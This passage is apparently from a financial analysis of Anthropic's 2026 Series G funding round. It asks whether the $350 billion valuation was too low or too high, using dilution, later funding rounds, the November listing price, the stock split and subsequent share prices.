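The 7.9% figure assumes that everyone paid the main price, but in Forge's October figures, Series G includes about 15 million cheaper shares, probably issued for old loans. They bring the Series G total to 128 million shares, or about 8.7% of the company. Some of the extra 0.8 percentage points may not be new dilution, because the investors who agreed on the $350 billion valuation had probably already counted the loans as shares.

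Many large owners had less reason to push for a higher price than employees, who held shares but could not buy more in the round. An owner that buys its proportional part of a round keeps the same percentage of the company at any price, because it gains from a low price as a buyer what it loses as an existing holder. Most of the key Series F investors bought again in Series G, though not all of them will have bought in proportion.

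### Why Anthropic might have held the price

By 7 January, GIC and Coatue had agreed to lead the round at a $350 billion valuation. Bloomberg warned that day only that the total might change, but *The Wall Street Journal* warned that the terms might change too. The price may have been set even earlier. In November, CNBC had reported a $350 billion valuation for the investment promised by Microsoft and Nvidia, which was due to form part of the next round. If Anthropic had promised those two companies that price, it would have had to renegotiate with them too before raising it.

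Negotiating a new price would also have taken time. Anthropic announced the finished round, with 37 named financial investors, sixteen days after the reported first close. Asking for a higher price halfway through would have given each later investor a reason to reconsider. Meanwhile, OpenAI was discussing up to $30 billion from SoftBank, so a delay could have left Anthropic competing with its main rival for investors' attention.

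Charging late investors a higher price would probably have required little extra paperwork. Anthropic's January charter already contained Series G shares at four different prices. The company probably amended that charter before the final close to make room for more full-price shares, and it could have used the same amendment to create a higher-priced class for late investors.

Investors who joined in February would have expected to pay the same price as GIC and Coatue, as latecomers to a private round usually do. This convention protects latecomers more than early investors, who would have been happy to see others pay more for the same shares. But by February, that price bought 56% more run-rate revenue than the year-end figures had shown. If demand was anywhere near what one investor claimed, some latecomers would probably have accepted a higher price. The convention therefore explains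 why Anthropic did not try to raise the price, even though it might have succeeded.

The price of Series G was already settled when most of the demand appeared, so only the size could respond easily. When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November, it set the price last, and strong demand raised both the price and the number of shares. On 17 November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still offered 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each. The banks running the sale collected orders from investors, and the next day Anthropic set the price at $83, above the estimated range (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). The number of shares rose to 980 million, before an extra allotment for the banks.

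Holding the price also let Anthropic choose its investors, because demand for shares exceeded supply. A company in that position may prefer owners who will keep their shares and buy again. In its February statement, GIC described a "lifecycle investment approach", meaning it backs a company through several stages. *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises a TechCrunch article, reports that GIC invested more than $4.5 billion over Series F, Series G and Series H. In November, CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026) reported that GIC would remain an owner after the listing.

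Other Series G investors returned too. Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia, which had all bought shares in February, led Series H in May, according to Anthropic (2026). It is hard to know how much the February price influenced their return. They might have come back after paying $333 a share, because the company's sales had more than tripled by then.

How investors behaved after the listing is weaker evidence. The Information's *Why Anthropic's VC Investors Aren't Letting Go* describes venture firms as holding on to their shares, and existing owners supplied only about 2% of the shares in the offering. But owners of a newly listed company usually have to agree not to sell for some months, so most of them may have had no choice.

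Keeping the price down also makes it easier to sell shares at a higher price in the next round. In January Anthropic expected to spend more cash than it brought in until 2028, so it had good reason to expect to need investors again. If a company sells shares at a lower price than in its previous round, the earlier investors' preferred shares typically convert into more ordinary shares, which dilutes everyone else. Employees' share awards also lose value. These awards are large at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) counts about 2.8 billion shares in options and stock units, compared with 13.1 billion shares that would be outstanding after the offering as then planned.

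Of these reasons, the terms already agreed and the wish to finish quickly have the best support, because they fit the order of events. Any company that expects to raise money again might also want to leave room for the next round, but there is no direct evidence that Anthropic's managers considered this.

### Other prices for the same shares

On 4 February Bloomberg reported a plan to let employees sell some of their shares at a $350 billion valuation, about the same price as the round. A company normally arranges such a sale and sets the price, so the valuation does not show what buyers in an open market would have paid. The planned sale may have given Anthropic another reason not to raise the Series G price, because raising it that week would have left employees selling for less than new investors were paying.

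Trading between private investors would be a better test, but no dated price from January or February seems to be public. Such prices can also be rough, as figures from later in the year show. Nasdaq Private Market, a marketplace for shares in unlisted companies, put Anthropic at $88.55 a share on 3 November, 7% above the listing price two weeks later. But the same page showed a highest bid of $260.80 and a lowest offer of $188.50. In a working market, a bid higher than an offer would trade at once, so the two orders were probably from different dates, or from before and after Anthropic split its shares in September.

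Google's investment is harder to explain. In April, two months after Series G closed, Google reportedly agreed to invest $10 billion at a $350 billion valuation, and up to $30 billion more if Anthropic met performance targets. Contracts filed with the prospectus allowed Google to tie the additional investment to revenue targets, according to Rijo. Anthropic's run-rate revenue had passed $30 billion by early April, so Google was paying less than 12 times that revenue. Investors in February had paid 25 times run-rate revenue on the same pre-money basis.

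Someone would very likely have paid more than a $350 billion valuation in April, because investors agreed to a pre-money valuation of $900 billion in May. Google may have had an earlier right to buy at the Series G price, or Anthropic may have accepted a low price because Google supplies it with chips and cloud computing. In either case, Anthropic's share price in spring 2026 depended on who was buying and what else they offered, which makes it less surprising that the company didn't charge the Series G investors as much as it could.

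### Was $350 billion too high?

In January, many people worried that Anthropic's valuation was already too high. It was 39 times the company's run-rate revenue at the end of 2025. Anthropic had just cut its gross margin forecast, and commentators had been warning since at least December that easy money was inflating an AI bubble. Faisal writes that the investors in these rounds paid despite these worries.

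In *Anthropic*, a research note for the data company PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) calculates what Anthropic would have to earn to justify its $965 billion valuation in Series H. Rolfes assumes that shareholders want a return of 12% a year and that growth settles at 3% in the long run. The valuation would then require $120 billion to $135 billion of free cash flow (the cash left after running costs, taxes and investment) in 2030. With gross margins of 40% to 50%, that would take $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue.

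The requirement scales in proportion to the valuation, so the same method can be applied roughly to Series G:

$345 billion to $450 billion × (380 ÷ 965) ≈ $136 billion to $177 billion of revenue in 2030.

That is about 10 to 13 times the February run rate, growth that would have seemed implausible for almost any other company. But Anthropic was forecasting as much as $55 billion of revenue for 2027. Investors who believed that forecast needed revenue to grow 35% to 48% a year for the three years after 2027, which is fast but far slower than the company was already growing. The disagreement over the price was therefore mostly about whether to believe the 2027 forecast.

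Margins were the other weak point, and the doubters had better evidence there. In Rolfes's pessimistic case, gross margins stay below 35%. Anthropic spent 71 cents on computing for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, when it closed Series G, and Rolfes takes this to mean a gross margin of about 29%. The true margin would be higher if some of that computing went to training new models instead of serving customers. Anthropic projected 56 cents for the second quarter, which would raise the margin to about 44% by the same calculation.

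Even in June, Rolfes included a scenario in which the Series G investors had overpaid. This pessimistic case values the company at $180 billion to $290 billion. Using the number of shares implied by the Series H price, that is $110 to $177 a share, or 58% to 32% less than the $259.14 they had paid. The middle case gives $336 to $534 a share, well above the Series G price but below the Series H price.

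Investors' own explanations for investing are less useful, partly because they gave them after the listing had brought them large paper gains. Chris Emanuel, GIC's head of technology investments, recalled early signs that developers liked Claude Code, which fits the sales figures well. Lillian Li of the Scottish asset manager Baillie Gifford mentioned strong revenue and "compelling gross margins", but citing margins is odd given the company's lowered margin forecast for 2025.

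### What later buyers paid

Share prices from before and after September 2026 are not directly comparable. 东方财富网's *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026), a brief item on a Chinese financial site, reports Anthropic's statement that it split its Class A and Class N shares ten for one on 17 September. Each new share was worth a tenth of an old one. The Series G shares were preferred shares, a different class, but each should have become convertible into ten times as many ordinary shares.

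Faisal reports that the venture firm Notable Capital made about 15 times its money on shares it bought in Series E, which confirms the split adjustment. The main Series E price was $56.09, or $5.61 after the split, and $83 is 14.8 times that. Without the adjustment, Notable would have made only about 1.5 times its money.

After the same adjustment, Series G investors paid $25.91 a share. The table compares later prices with that.

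| Date | Event | Price after the split | Multiple of the Series G price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 September 2025 | Series F | $14.10 | 0.5 |
| 12 February 2026 | Series G | $25.91 | 1.0 |
| 28 May | Series H | $58.90 | 2.3 |
| 18 November | Price of the stock-market listing | $83.00 | 3.2 |
| 19 November | First day's close | $97.17 | 3.7 |
| Late November | Lowest price since the listing | $73.85 | 2.8 |
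| 30 November | Close | $106.45 | 4.1 |
| 4 December | Record high during trading | $124.17 | 4.8 |

Series H came fifteen weeks after Series G. Anthropic raised $65 billion at $589.01 a share before the split, with a post-money valuation of $965 billion. That valuation was 2.5 times Series G's, and it again rose by more than the share price. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes a quarterly filing in which Amazon raised the value of its Anthropic preferred shares by about $50.5 billion. Amazon based the increase on the price of the new round, so it is not an independent estimate of what Anthropic was worth.

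In the November listing, Anthropic and some existing owners sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic also sold $26 billion of nonvoting shares to seven business partners, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, at the same price, this time without a discount.

Oreskovic put the valuation at about $1.5 trillion, nearly four times the Series G valuation of $380 billion, although the share price had risen 3.2-fold. The share count again explains the gap. Bot Mutiny's figures add up to about 15.9 billion shares, including options and stock units. The extra shares Anthropic eventually sold, and the roughly 1.84 billion Amazon could get for its notes, would bring the total to a little over 18 billion. At $83 each, that many shares would be worth about $1.5 trillion.

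Faisal's headline has a similar problem. It credits three investors with a 15-fold gain, but that was Notable's return on its Series E investment. GIC invested $4.5 billion and ended up with about 1% of the company. At a $1.5 trillion valuation, that stake is worth about $15 billion, a little over three times what GIC paid.

Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed that day at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). The following week they fell to $73.85, below the listing price, but they closed at $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). On 4 December they reached $124.17 and then dropped to $114.44 by 9:47 a.m. in New York, according to *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻.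 That is still 4.4 times the Series G price.

So far, the people who thought $350 billion was too high have been wrong by a wide margin. Even the low in late November was nearly three times what Series G investors paid. The doubters' general worry remains, however. After the listing, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) quoted a strategist who called it the largest offering in history, "late in the A.I. cycle". If AI shares in general are too expensive, the high price in December shows only that investors could find someone willing to pay more, not that the January price was sensible.

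### Could Anthropic have charged more in January?

In hindsight, the fixed price was expensive for existing owners. At a $450 billion valuation, Anthropic would have issued 26 million fewer shares. Those shares were worth $6.7 billion in February, but about $21 billion at the November listing price. This may suggest that the company should have asked for more.

But in February, the sales that justified the later prices had not happened yet. The May price was higher because the business was much bigger. Between Series G and Series H, run-rate revenue grew to about 3.4 times its February level, while the share price grew to 2.3 times. The post-money valuation was 27 times run-rate revenue in February and 20.5 times in May. At the February multiple, Series H would have valued the company at nearly $1.3 trillion.

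Anthropic's revenue grew faster than the company expected. By early April, its run rate had passed its reported goal for the end of 2026. An investor in January who relied on the company's own figures could reasonably have thought a $350 billion valuation was generous. A $450 billion valuation would have been 50 times the run rate at the end of 2025.

The reports of excess demand don't settle the question either. They cover how much investors wanted to buy at a $350 billion valuation, and demand usually shrinks as the price rises. The one reported estimate is little help in judging how many of those investors would still have invested at $450 billion. Even the banks that ran the November listing, which could see orders from the whole market, could not find a price that lasted. They chose $83, the first trade was at $111.50, and within about a week the shares had fallen by a third from that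 first trade.

The case for a higher price is stronger for February. Applying the year-end multiple to the run rate on 12 February would have given a valuation of about $544 billion. Investors knew more by then, enough of them wanted shares for Anthropic to turn some away, and the company still had billions of dollars of stock to sell. It could probably have charged the last investors somewhat more than the first, though perhaps not at a $544 billion valuation, since a fast-growing company's multiple tends to fall as it gets larger. But that would have meant breaking the convention that everyone in a round pays the same price, in order to sell perhaps one percentage point less of the company.
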